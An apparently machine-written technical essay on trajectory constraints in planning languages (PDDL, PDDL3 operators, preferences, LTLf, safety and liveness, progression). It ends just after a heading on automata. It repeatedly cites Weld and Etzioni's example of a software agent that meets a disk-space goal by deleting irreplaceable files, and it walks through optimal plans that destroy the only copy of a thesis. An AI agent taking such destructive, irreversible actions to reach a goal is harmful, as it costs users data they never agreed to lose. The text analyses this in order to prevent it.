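# Trajectory constraints and safety conditions in planning languages

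## Planning models, plans and closed domains

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, Geffner and Bonet trace the field to the General Problem Solver of 1959, one of the first AI programs.

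An ordinary goal describes the state in which a plan should end. Some planning languages also allow trajectory constraints, which are conditions on a plan's trajectory, the whole sequence of states it passes through from the initial state to the last. For example, a constraint might require that a robot never enter a certain room, or that it switch off a machine before opening it. Trajectory constraints are a natural way to express safety conditions because a planner that enforces them returns only plans that satisfy them. The value of this guarantee depends on the domain model, which is the description of predicates, actions, preconditions and effects that the planner searches over.

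### States, actions and plans

The simplest kind of planning, and the one in which the guarantee is easiest to see, goes by the name of classical planning. Geffner and Bonet define its model by six parts:

- a finite set S of states,
- a known initial state s₀,
- a non-empty set of goal states,
- for each state s, the set A(s) of actions that are applicable in s,
- a transition function f, where f(a, s) is the single state that follows when the agent does action a in state s,
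- a positive cost c(a, s) for doing so.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, with each action applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest cost. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest.

The model is like a map in which states are places, actions are one-way roads between them, and planning is the search for a route. A typical search program keeps a collection of states that it has reached but not yet examined. It removes one and checks whether it is a goal state. If so, the program returns the route that led there; if not, it adds the states reachable from it by one action and repeats the process. Breadth-first search, which examines the states nearest the start first, finds a shortest plan when all costs are equal.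 The result of the goal check depends only on the state being examined, not on the earlier states along the route.

Writing out every state is infeasible for all but very small problems, so planning languages describe states by their properties. A predicate is a property or relation with one or more variables, such as `exists(f)`, where f stands for any file. Replacing each variable with an object gives an atom, such as `exists(thesis)`, which is true or false in any given state. A state is the set of atoms that are true in it, so n atoms allow for 2ⁿ states.

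STRIPS, a language that researchers at SRI devised in the late 1960s to control a robot called Shakey, describes an action by three lists of atoms. The precondition list holds what must be true before the agent can act, the add list what the action makes true, and the delete list what it makes false. The last two are the action's effects. An action a is applicable in s if s contains all its preconditions, and the next state is

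f(a, s) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

that is, the old state minus the deleted atoms, plus the added ones.

Action descriptions, like predicates, usually contain variables, and instantiation replaces these with particular objects. *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides by Nau (2025), gives an example with a robot at a dock with three locations. Instantiating one description of a move from place l to place m produces nine actions, but only four can ever be applicable, because the precondition requires the two places to be adjacent.

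*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) includes a set C of constraints in the planning problem, alongside the initial state, actions and goal. Under its definition, a plan is valid if and only if each action's precondition holds when the action is applied, the last state satisfies the goal, and the whole state sequence satisfies every constraint in C. If C is empty, this is the classical definition of a valid plan.

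### PDDL

Most planners today take problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it for a planning competition (*PDDL*, 1998), hoping that a common notation would let research groups share problems and compare their planners' performance. The International Planning Competition (IPC) has used successive versions since, and IPC's *PDDL2.1*, a page on the 2002 version, calls PDDL the standard language for encoding planning domains.

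A PDDL task has a domain part, which lists the predicates and action descriptions, and a problem part, which lists the objects, the atoms that are true at the start, and the goal. One domain can be used with any number of problems. According to Ghallab and colleagues, the language should express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. It should leave out "advice", meaning hints about which action to try for which goal. A trajectory constraint fits neither category, because the planner must obey it, unlike advice, and it does not describe what can happen, as physics does. In PDDL3, a later version, trajectory constraints have their own place in the language.

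### What the description leaves out

A list of true atoms does not determine which atoms are false, so planners make the closed-world assumption that any atom not listed as true is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is the classic statement of this assumption and uses an airline as its example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not go there.

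In a smaller example of Reiter's, a database names four teachers and three students and lists four facts about who teaches whom. A query asks which teachers do not teach student B. On a strictly logical reading, no teacher can be named, because the database contains no negative facts and a true pairing may simply be unrecorded. Under the closed-world assumption, the other eight possible pairings are false, so the answer is the two teachers with no entry for B. Listing negative facts by hand would be absurd in any large domain, since they vastly outnumber the positive ones. Reiter notes, however, that leaving them implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain.

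PDDL makes this assumption about the initial state unless the domain explicitly declares otherwise. The assumption suits a puzzle better than a real computer, as Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) found in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* when they built a planner for a software agent working in UNIX. Given the goal of write-protecting every file in a directory, a classical planner replaces "every file" with the files on its list and protects those. If the list is incomplete, the planner reports success while some files are still unprotected. Their planner therefore treated an unlisted fact as unknown unless the agent had done something to settle it, such as running the command that lists everything in a directory. A safety condition about "every file" has the same weakness, because it covers only the files on the list.

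The closed-world assumption concerns a single state. A separate assumption is that an action changes only what its effects list, and every other atom keeps its truth value. The STRIPS formula above includes this rule, as does the definition of PDDL by Ghallab and colleagues. The modeller must therefore list every change an action makes. In the toy domain of stacked blocks, for example, moving block A from B to C frees the top of B. If the modeller omits that effect, the planner will treat the top of B as still covered.

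Planning researchers call a setting closed when it meets these assumptions and a few further conditions. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), a paper on how to stop software agents from doing damage while they follow orders, lists the usual assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, only the agent causes change, and each action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. A closed domain is one whose description includes all its objects, predicates and actions, and where nothing changes except through one of those actions.

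Few real environments are like this, as Nau acknowledges on the second slide, adding that the resulting prediction errors are acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That seems fair for parcel delivery, but it is less reassuring for safety conditions, which people tend to write where errors would have severe consequences.

### An agent that frees disk space

Weld and Etzioni open with a user who tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, but the user then discovers that it did so by deleting irreplaceable documents that had no backup on tape. A version of this example with a single file is small enough to work through completely.

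There are two predicates. `exists(f)` means that file f is on the disk, and `on-tape(f)` means that there is a copy of f on tape. There are also two actions:

- `archive(f)` requires `exists(f)` and adds `on-tape(f)`.
- `delete(f)` requires `exists(f)` and removes `exists(f)`.

The only file is a thesis, which exists on disk but not on tape. The goal is for it to no longer exist on disk. The PDDL version below uses `on-disk` instead of `exists`, because PDDL reserves `exists` for the existential quantifier.

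```
(define (domain files)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types file)
  (:predicates (on-disk ?f - file) (on-tape ?f - file))
  (:action archive
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
    :effect (on-tape ?f))
  (:action delete
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
    :effect (not (on-disk ?f))))

(define (problem free-space)
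  (:domain files)
  (:objects thesis - file)
  (:init (on-disk thesis))
  (:goal (not (on-disk thesis))))
```

The problem part nowhere mentions the tape. By the closed-world assumption, that silence means the thesis has no backup.

The initial state, {`exists(thesis)`}, does not satisfy the goal, so any plan needs at least one action. Two actions are applicable. `archive(thesis)` leads to {`exists(thesis)`, `on-tape(thesis)`}, where the file is still on the disk. `delete(thesis)` leads to the empty set, where neither atom is true and the goal holds. The shortest plan is therefore `delete(thesis)` alone, which destroys the only copy.

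The deletion is also permanent. Both actions require `exists(thesis)`, so no action is applicable in the empty state and no later step can bring the thesis back. Yet the plan is valid by definition, and it is an optimal solution to the problem the planner received. A careful user would have preferred `archive(thesis)` followed by `delete(thesis)`, but that plan is twice as long and the goal does not require a copy on tape.

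An easy repair is to change the goal to "`on-tape(thesis)` and not `exists(thesis)`". The one-action plan then fails because it ends in a state with no tape copy. Since `archive` requires the file to exist, the copying has to come before the deletion, and the shortest plan is now the one the careful user wanted. The same repair works for a disk with thousands of files, where the user does not care which files are deleted, if the goal includes a clause requiring every file on the list to be either still on the disk or on tape.

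So the goal in this example was incomplete. The loss of the thesis is permanent, so it is still present in the last state, and a goal that describes that state more fully rules it out. If careful goals are enough, one might ask why anybody needs trajectory constraints at all.

### A state passed through and left again

They are not always enough. Weld and Etzioni also mention files that must stay read-protected so that other users of the machine cannot open them, and this kind of condition behaves differently. Suppose that a second file, `grades`, holds exam marks and is protected, and the user wants it printed. The agent can do this in two ways. It can lift the protection with `unprotect(grades)`, which adds `readable(grades)`, print the file with an ordinary print action that works only on readable files, and then protect it again. Or it can log in as the file's owner, print from the owner's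 session, which needs no change to the protection, and log out. The goal is for the marks to be printed, the file to be protected and no owner's session to be open.

| | Lifting the protection | Using the owner's session |
|---|---|---|
| Start | exists | exists |
| After step 1 | exists, readable | exists, owner-session |
| After step 2 | exists, readable, printed | exists, owner-session, printed |
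| After step 3 | exists, printed | exists, printed |

Both plans have three actions, and no shorter plan reaches the goal. One of them leaves the marks open to everyone on the machine in two of its four states. But both plans end in the same state, so any goal written as a condition on the final state accepts both or rejects both.

There are two obvious workarounds. A modeller could give `unprotect` a high cost. This would steer a planner away from the action if it must return the lowest-cost plan, but many planners accept any reasonably good plan, so a high cost doesn't rule the action out. A modeller could also add a new predicate, such as `was-exposed(f)`, which `unprotect` makes true and no action makes false. This works because the final state then records whether `f` was ever exposed, and some planners enforce trajectory constraints by adding such predicates automatically. But the predicate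 is a way to implement a condition on the trajectory, and the user still needs a way to state that condition.

In the first version of PDDL, Ghallab and colleagues included a `:safety` field, illustrated with a softbot that must not delete files without a tape backup. But their rule accepts a plan if every safety condition holds at its end, even if the plan broke one along the way. The plan that exposes the marks and then protects them again therefore passes. IPC's *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's versions, records that the subset for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints, along with other features that the competition had not used.

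A constraint on the whole trajectory can require `readable(grades)` to be false in every state. The plan that uses `unprotect` is then invalid from its first step, while the plan that uses the owner's session remains valid. The exclusion has no gaps in this small domain, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the constraint, because somebody wrote the model by hand and listed every file, action and effect. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee remains when a planner has learned its model from data and nobody has a complete list of what its actions do. Weld and Etzioni ended their paper with a closely related question, asking above all how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

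## What PDDL3 constraints and temporal-logic goals can say

PDDL has had a notation for conditions on a whole trajectory since 2005, when Gerevini and Long proposed it in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* for the fifth International Planning Competition (IPC-5), held in 2006. They mainly wanted to improve the quality of plans rather than their safety. In domains without numbers, earlier versions of PDDL could measure a plan's quality only by its size, and they wanted users to be able to ask for more specific things, such as a delivery plan in which no truck visits a city twice.

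PDDL3 constraints are also meant to express rules of conduct, such as laws and operating procedures, which do not physically limit what an agent can do but which every valid plan must respect. PDDL3 allows constraints in the domain file as well as the problem file because some of them are "safety conditions, or operating conditions". A constraint in the domain file applies to every problem that uses the domain, so nobody has to remember to add it when writing a new goal.

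The rule that would have saved the thesis looks like this in PDDL3:

```
(:constraints
  (always (or (on-disk thesis) (on-tape thesis))))
```

It requires `exists(thesis)` or `on-tape(thesis)` to be true in every state (`on-disk` again stands in for the reserved word `exists`). Deleting the file straight away leads to a state where neither is true, so that plan is invalid. Archiving and then deleting passes through three states, each with at least one of the two atoms, so this plan is valid, and it is now the shortest. The goal can stay exactly as the careless user wrote it. To protect every file on the list, a modeller would put a quantified version in the domain file:

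```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?f - file)
    (or (on-disk ?f) (on-tape ?f)))))
```

### The ten operators

`always` is one of ten operators defined over the trajectory S₀, …, Sₙ that a plan generates, where S₀ is the initial state and each state Sᵢ begins at time tᵢ. If the plan is a plain sequence of actions, tᵢ = i, the number of actions so far. S ⊨ φ means that the formula φ is true in state S.

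A goal with no operator in front of it still refers to the last state, so problems written before PDDL3 keep their meaning.

Gerevini and Long defined eight of the operators formally and explained `hold-during` and `hold-after` in words. For those two, the table follows the formal clauses in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017). A condition that begins with "if Sᵢ ⊨ φ" applies to every i from 0 to n.

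| Operator | Condition on the trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | Sₙ ⊨ φ | The marks are protected when the plan ends. |
| `(always φ)` | Sᵢ ⊨ φ for every i | Other users can never read the marks. |
| `(sometime φ)` | Sᵢ ⊨ φ for some i | The thesis is on tape at some point. |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | if Sᵢ ⊨ φ, there is a j ≥ i such that φ is true in Sᵢ, …, Sⱼ and false in all later states | The agent opens at most one owner's session. |
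| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | if Sᵢ ⊨ φ, then Sⱼ ⊨ ψ for some j < i | Before the thesis leaves the disk, it has been on tape. |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | if Sᵢ ⊨ φ, then Sⱼ ⊨ ψ for some j ≥ i | If the marks become readable, they are protected again later. |
| `(within t φ)` | Sᵢ ⊨ φ for some i with tᵢ ≤ t | The thesis is on tape by time 10. |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | if Sᵢ ⊨ φ, then Sⱼ ⊨ ψ for some j ≥ i with tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ t | An owner's session closes within 5 time units. |
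| `(hold-during u v φ)` | φ is true at all times from u up to but not including v, with Sₙ counted as lasting indefinitely | The tape drive is on from time 20 to time 30. |
| `(hold-after t φ)` | Sᵢ ⊨ φ for some i with tᵢ > t; if tₙ ≤ t, then Sₙ ⊨ φ | The printer is free at some time after 30. |

The formulas φ and ψ describe single states and may not contain further temporal operators. Action preconditions may not contain them either. Much of the later research deals only with the five operators that involve neither numbers nor the end of the plan: `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`. The 2025 paper by Mantenoglou and colleagues also covers these five.

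### Where the names mislead

Several operators mean something slightly different from what their names suggest, and for a safety condition the difference can matter a good deal.

`at-most-once` allows a condition to hold during a single unbroken interval of any length. The constraint `(at-most-once (readable grades))` therefore accepts a plan that makes the grades readable, prints forty other documents and then protects the grades again. It rejects a plan that makes the grades readable for one state, protects them, and later makes them readable for one more. The second plan exposes the grades for far less time, so `at-most-once` is the wrong operator for limiting how long they are exposed.

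`sometime-before` requires a strictly earlier state. If its first condition is already true in S₀, no earlier state exists and no plan can satisfy the constraint. Gerevini and Long illustrate the operator with trucks that may visit one city only after visiting another, and they add in brackets that no truck starts in the first city. Without that proviso their example could fail before any truck had moved. `always` has a similar problem, since it covers the initial state too. Suppose that the object list includes a file that somebody deleted last week without a backup. The domain-wide rule about files is then false in S₀, and no problem with that file on its list has a valid plan. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, describe a translation program that checks for both cases at the outset and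 reports the problem as unsolvable. (Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraint avoids the difficulty by protecting only what was true at the start.)

A further weakness of `sometime-before` is that the earlier condition need not last. Consider

```
(sometime-before (not (on-disk thesis)) (on-tape thesis))
```

In the original file domain, this has the same effect as the `always` constraint. The two differ if the domain also has an action that erases a tape copy. A plan that archives the thesis, erases the tape and then deletes the file satisfies the `sometime-before` constraint, because the thesis was once on tape, but it destroys every copy. The `always` constraint rules this plan out. One earlier state can also satisfy `sometime-before` for any number of later ones, so if a rule requires permission before an agent opens a private folder, permission given once covers every later visit.

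`sometime-after`, by contrast, allows the second condition to hold in the same state as the first. Gerevini and Long use it to require that a used taxi be cleaned once it is at the depot, but a taxi that is already clean when it arrives also satisfies the constraint.

The position of a quantifier also affects a constraint's meaning. `(sometime (forall (?f - file) (on-tape ?f)))` requires a single state in which every file is on tape. With `forall` outside `sometime`, each file must be on tape in some state, but not necessarily the same one, so a plan could reuse one small tape for all the files in turn.

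`hold-after` has the least reliable name. Gerevini and Long describe it as requiring φ to be true after time t, which most people would take to mean from then on. The formal clause requires φ to be true in only one state after t. They also suggest expressing the operator through `sometime-after`, using a dummy atom that becomes true at time t and stays true. This gives a third meaning, in which φ must be true in the last state, because the dummy atom is true there, but may be false at any earlier point. A modeller who needs φ to stay true from time t onward can use `hold-during` with an end time later than any plan could reach.

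### Preferences and what they cost

All the constraints so far are hard, so a plan that violates one is invalid. PDDL3 also has preferences, which affect a plan's quality but not its validity, as *PDDL3.0*, the IPC-5 competition's page on the language, explains. The user writes `(preference name …)` around a goal or constraint, and the whole expression always counts as true when a planner checks whether a plan is valid. Violations matter only in the plan metric, a formula that the planner tries to minimise or maximise, where `(is-violated name)` is the number of preferences with that name that the plan violates.

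Suppose the user turns the rule about the thesis into a preference with a penalty of 8. Let archiving cost 10, because the tape drive is slow, and deleting cost 1. The variable `total-cost` adds up the action costs.

```
(:constraints
  (preference backup
    (always (or (on-disk thesis) (on-tape thesis)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost) (* 8 (is-violated backup))))
```

| Plan | Cost of actions | Penalty | Total |
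|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| archive, delete | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Both plans are valid, and the lower-cost one incurs the penalty and destroys the only copy of the thesis. When archiving costs 10, any penalty above 10 would reverse the ranking. If a queue for the tape drive raises the cost of archiving to 30, a penalty of 20 is no longer enough.

Gerevini and Long give a less serious example with the same outcome. An office worker has three jobs to finish and would like to take a coffee break, take it when everyone else does, and review a paper. Each hour adds 5 to the plan's score, and violating the three preferences adds 2, 4 and 1 respectively. Lower scores are better. The best of the three plans they compare takes four hours, violates every preference and scores 27. A six-hour plan with a solitary break and the review scores 34, and an eight-hour plan that satisfies every preference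 scores 40. The metric works as intended here because the worker wants to go home, but it treats a lost thesis the same way, as a penalty added to the total.

Once a plan has violated an `always` preference, further violations of the same preference also add no penalty. A plan that exposes the marks in one state therefore gets the same penalty as a plan that exposes them throughout.

This makes the placement of `forall` important again. With `forall` inside the preference, `(is-violated backup)` is at most 1, however many files the plan destroys. With `forall` outside, each file has its own preference and the penalties add up. A penalty of 12 is enough to protect a single file, because the metric is 13 if the plan destroys the file and 11 if it archives the file first. If the goal is to remove two files and `forall` is inside, the metric is 2 + 12 = 14 for destroying both and 22 for archiving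 both, so a planner that minimises the metric destroys them. With `forall` outside, the metric for destroying both is 2 + 24 = 26, so the planner archives them.

Gerevini and Long acknowledge in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* that it is hard to choose a penalty that always outweighs the other terms in a plan metric. The penalty must exceed the highest total those terms could reach in any plan, which may be impossible to determine. They suggest limiting the other terms instead, by minimising `(is-violated C)` + 1 − 1/`total-time`. For plans that last at least one time unit, 1 − 1/`total-time` is at least 0 and less than 1, so violating C always increases the metric more than any delay does. For shorter plans, 1/`total-time` can be arbitrarily large and the guarantee fails, so the choice of time unit matters.

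Even with a perfect metric, a preference does not prohibit anything. Like a high action cost, it affects only a planner that optimizes the metric, and even that planner will return a plan that violates the preference if every plan does. With the hard constraint, no valid plan exists for removing the thesis on a machine without a tape drive, so the planner reports failure and the file stays where it is.

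IPC-5 focused mostly on preferences. Gerevini's *5th International Planning Competition* (2006) reports that three of the competition's six domain categories tested preferences and one tested hard trajectory constraints. Five of the twelve competing planners could handle at least some PDDL3 features. In one benchmark domain, trucks buy goods at markets and bring them to a depot. Gerevini and Long explain that how a plan achieved its goals mattered less in that problem than achieving them, so four of the trajectory preferences had weights of only 1 to 3, while preferences for storing larger amounts of goods had weights of 8 to 12. Two preferences about the order of storing goods were exceptions, with weights of 13. Ranking goals above how they are achieved makes sense for shopping, but a safety condition needs nearly the opposite ranking.

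Hard constraints proved difficult for planners. *Deterministic planning in the fifth international planning competition* (Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, 2009) lists them among the issues left open after the competition. Bonassi and colleagues wanted to test planners on hard constraints without numbers, but the competition's problems contained none. They made their own by running planners on the preference problems and turning the preferences that the resulting plans satisfied into hard constraints.

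### PDDL3 as part of temporal logic

The PDDL3 operators come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify concurrent programs. Planning researchers had adopted LTL before PDDL3. Bacchus and Kabanza's planner TLPlan accepted temporally extended goals, which are goals about the whole course of a plan, such as keeping a condition true throughout or achieving it before a deadline. Gerevini and Long based the meaning of the PDDL3 operators on TLPlan's. A hard constraint can therefore be seen as another temporally extended goal, and *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search* (Baier, Hussell and colleagues, 2006) treats it as one in its extension of TLPlan.

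Standard LTL describes infinite sequences of states, whereas plans end. The version for finite sequences is LTLf, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula is true at position i of a sequence whose final position is *last*:

- An atom is true at i if the state at i contains it. Negation and conjunction have their usual meanings.
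- ○φ ("next φ") is true at i if i < *last* and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j.

Two abbreviations are enough for most uses. The formula ◇φ ("eventually φ") stands for *true* U φ, and □φ ("always φ") stands for ¬◇¬φ. A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

Three of the PDDL3 operators translate directly: `always` is □φ, `sometime` is ◇φ, and `sometime-after` is □(φ → ◇ψ). `sometime-before` needs "weak until" (W), which is like U except that φ W ψ is also true if φ holds to the end and ψ never does. The formula is (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) W (ψ ∧ ¬φ), which means that neither condition holds until a state where ψ is true and φ is still false.

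For `at-most-once`, Gerevini and Long give □(φ → (φ U □¬φ)), which is slightly too strict. If φ becomes true once and stays true through the end of the plan, no state satisfies □¬φ, so the formula is false even though the direct definition accepts the plan. Replacing U with W fixes this.

Finite sequences also change the meaning of familiar formulas. On an infinite sequence, □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often. On a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ is true in the last state, because there is no later state in which φ could be true. ◇□φ, "from some point on, always φ", means the same thing on a finite sequence. The LTLf constraint "eventually the marks are protected for good" is therefore equivalent to an ordinary goal that the marks are protected in the last state.

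Another common approach keeps the infinite semantics and extends the plan by repeating its last state forever. Bauer and Haslum study this approach in detail in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. The two approaches differ on the value of ○φ at the final position. In LTLf it is always false, because there is no next state, while with repetition it has the same truth value as φ. PDDL3 has no ○ ("next") operator, so this difference does not arise there.

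De Giacomo and Vardi also show that a STRIPS problem can be written in LTLf. One formula requires an action's precondition to be true just before the action, another requires its effects to be true just after, and a third requires every atom outside its add and delete lists to keep its truth value. Together with formulas for the initial state, the goal and the rule of one action per step, these are satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. The assumption that actions change only what their effects list becomes an explicit premise, alongside any constraint the user adds.

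LTLf cannot express some patterns that regular expressions can, such as "the sequence has an even number of states", but few safety conditions are likely to depend on them. A more serious limit for safety is that LTLf, like any linear-time logic, describes only the sequence of states that occurs, not the ones that could have occurred. For example, a user might want the agent never to enter a state from which the original files can no longer be recovered. This condition depends on the options available in each state, so an LTLf formula can express it only if the modeller supplies a predicate such as `recoverable` and keeps it correct in every action's effects.

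### What PDDL3 left out

Gerevini and Long kept the language small because the teams entering IPC-5 had little time to adapt their planners. They left out "until" and free nesting of operators, so PDDL3 has no direct way to write "every time a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded". They left out "next" because, when several parts of a plan run at the same time, the next change of state may come from an unrelated part, so "in the next state" may not refer to anything the user had in mind.

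The most important omission for safety is that constraints cannot refer to actions. Gerevini and Long saw the value of allowing this but restricted PDDL3 to conditions on states. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, give a small example of what this excludes. Two actions, a₁ and a₂, both add the atom e₀, and a third action, a₃, requires e₀ and achieves the goal. The plans (a₁, a₃) and (a₂, a₃) pass through the same states, so no constraint on states can accept one and reject the other.

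The same thing could happen with the exam marks, where the plan that used the owner's session could be told apart from the plan that lifted the protection only because the modeller had included the predicates `readable` and `owner-session`. If an agent can copy a file to tape with either its own password or a stolen one, and both actions have the single effect `on-tape(f)`, a PDDL3 constraint cannot forbid the theft. The modeller can add a predicate that records it, but only by anticipating the problem and changing the action descriptions.

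Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala therefore apply the operators to the sequence of actions. They also add `always-next`, which requires one action to immediately follow another, and `pattern`, which requires a series of actions in a given order. A modeller can then forbid an action in one line without changing the domain. `at-most-once` now allows at most one occurrence of the action, which is closer to its name. Micheli and Scala, in *Temporal Planning with Temporal Metric Trajectory Constraints*, extend the idea to the timing of actions, for uses such as production plants where each item has to go through specified steps on a precise schedule.

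A constraint that forbids the action `delete` doesn't block other actions that remove files, while a constraint on `on-disk` covers every action whose listed effects include the removal. Which kind is more reliable depends on whether the modeller is more confident of having listed all the harmful actions or all the relevant effects.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than most people do. The term goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which divides the properties one has to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as two processes using the same printer at once. A liveness property states that something will happen, such as every print job eventually being done.

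Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states. If a program stops, they repeat its final state forever to make the sequence infinite. The notation σᵢ means the first i states of a sequence σ.

- P is a safety property if, for every sequence σ outside P, there is some i such that every continuation of σᵢ is also outside P.
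- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that lies in P.

When a sequence violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo the violation. Any finite sequence of steps can still be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the one that every sequence satisfies.

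Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each of them is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea is simple without it. Given a property P, let C be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be continued into P. C is a safety property and contains P. Let L contain everything in P and everything outside C. The sequences in both C and L are exactly those in P, so it remains to show that L is a liveness property. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

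The property "the thesis stays on disk until it is on tape" has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is that the thesis does not leave the disk before it is on tape, and the liveness part is that somebody eventually copies it to tape. A user who cares only about not losing the thesis needs just the safety part.

Strictly speaking, the term "liveness" does not suit plans very well. De Giacomo and Vardi note that people often define liveness properties as those that no finite run can settle, whereas every property is settled once a plan ends. In planning, we can still ask whether a longer plan could repair a violation. Bonassi and colleagues sort the five operators that take no numbers on this basis, and Marzal and colleagues analyse the others.

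| Operators | When a violation becomes final |
|---|---|
| `always`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` | at the first state that breaks the constraint |
| `within`, `always-within` | when the deadline passes |
| `hold-during` | when φ is false at some time inside the interval |
| `sometime`, `sometime-after`, `at end`, `hold-after` | never, since a longer plan could still satisfy the constraint |

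Some conditions that people would call safety conditions are not safety properties. One example is "If you unprotect the marks, protect them again afterwards", which translates to `sometime-after`. If a trajectory satisfies `always`, `at-most-once` or `sometime-before`, any beginning of it does too, so these constraints still hold if a power cut stops the plan halfway. An interruption can violate `sometime-after`, however. A plan that unprotects the marks, prints them and protects them again satisfies the constraint, but a crash just after the printing leaves the marks open to everyone.

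"Never" in the last row also needs qualifying, because the definitions consider every conceivable continuation, including those that no available action could produce. In the file domain, `(sometime (on-tape thesis))` is a liveness property, so logically it can still be satisfied after any number of steps. But once the agent has deleted the thesis without archiving it, no action is applicable and the constraint can never be met. Detecting such dead ends requires reasoning about the domain model as well as the formula.

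This classification determines how early a planner can reject a bad plan. The planner can discard a partial plan, and every plan that extends it, as soon as an `always` constraint fails. It has to keep a partial plan that has not yet satisfied a `sometime` constraint, because that plan may still turn out to be valid. It also has to track which constraints remain unsatisfied, which it can do by running an automaton alongside the search, rewriting the formula after each action, or compiling the constraint away beforehand.

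## How planners enforce the constraints

### Rewriting the formula after each action

TLPlan, the planner whose temporal formulas gave the PDDL3 operators their meaning, enforces a formula by rewriting it as the search proceeds. After each action it works out what the rest of the plan must still satisfy, given the states so far. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, call this operation progression. For a formula f and a current state w, the main rules are:

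- If f has no temporal operators, Progress(f, w) is TRUE if f holds in w and FALSE if it does not.
- Progress(○f₁, w) = f₁.
- Progress(□f₁, w) = Progress(f₁, w) ∧ □f₁.
- Progress(◇f₁, w) = Progress(f₁, w) ∨ ◇f₁.
- Progress(f₁ U f₂, w) = Progress(f₂, w) ∨ (Progress(f₁, w) ∧ (f₁ U f₂)).

The planner then simplifies the result, for example by replacing FALSE ∧ φ with FALSE. It expands a quantifier into one copy of the formula for each object, which works only if the set of objects is finite.

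For example, the rule that the thesis must always be on disk or on tape is written □(`exists(thesis)` ∨ `on-tape(thesis)`). The condition in parentheses is true in the initial state, so the formula progresses to TRUE ∧ □(…), which simplifies to the original formula. If the planner then tries `delete(thesis)`, the condition is false in the resulting state, so the formula becomes FALSE and the planner drops that branch. If it tries `archive(thesis)` first, the condition stays true after both that action and the deletion that follows.

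Other formulas gain obligations as the plan proceeds. The rule that the exam marks must be protected again after any exposure is □(`readable(grades)` → ◇¬`readable(grades)`). This formula stays the same while the marks are protected. Once `unprotect(grades)` makes them readable, it becomes ◇¬`readable(grades)` ∧ □(…), and the rest of the plan must satisfy the first conjunct. Protecting the marks again makes that conjunct TRUE, and it drops out. If the plan ends while the marks are still readable, the conjunct is false, because Bacchus and Kabanza treat the last state as repeating forever, and the plan fails.

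Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a sequence of states satisfies a formula f from position i onward if and only if it satisfies Progress(f, wᵢ) from position i + 1 onward. No sequence satisfies FALSE, so the planner never loses a valid plan by pruning a branch whose formula has become FALSE. The planner can still search branches that contain no valid plan, because a formula can be unsatisfiable without ever simplifying to FALSE. For example, ◇p ∧ □¬p progresses to itself in any state where p is false, so the planner can keep searching below that state indefinitely.

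Progression also changes what counts as a repeated state. An ordinary planner can discard a state it has reached before, because the path to that state does not matter. With a constraint such as "open at most one owner's session", two paths to the same state may produce different formulas, and only one of those formulas may allow another session. The planner therefore has to search over pairs of a state and a formula.

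Bacchus and Kabanza mainly wanted to make planning faster. For problems with stacked blocks, they wrote formulas that rule out any plan that takes apart a tower already in its final form or adds blocks to a tower that will have to come down. They said that planners of the time, which lacked such formulas, could handle at most 11 or 12 blocks. The same method can enforce a user's safety condition, but it only removes branches that violate the formula and doesn't show which remaining branch leads to the goal. This matters little for `always`, but with `sometime` the planner may search for a long time before it happens on a state that satisfies the formula.

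### Tracking an automaton alongside the state

A finite automaton does much the same job, but with the rewriting done in advance. It has a finite number of internal states, reads the trajectory one planning state at a time, and moves between its internal states according to what it reads. It accepts the trajectory if it finishes in an internal state marked as accepting.

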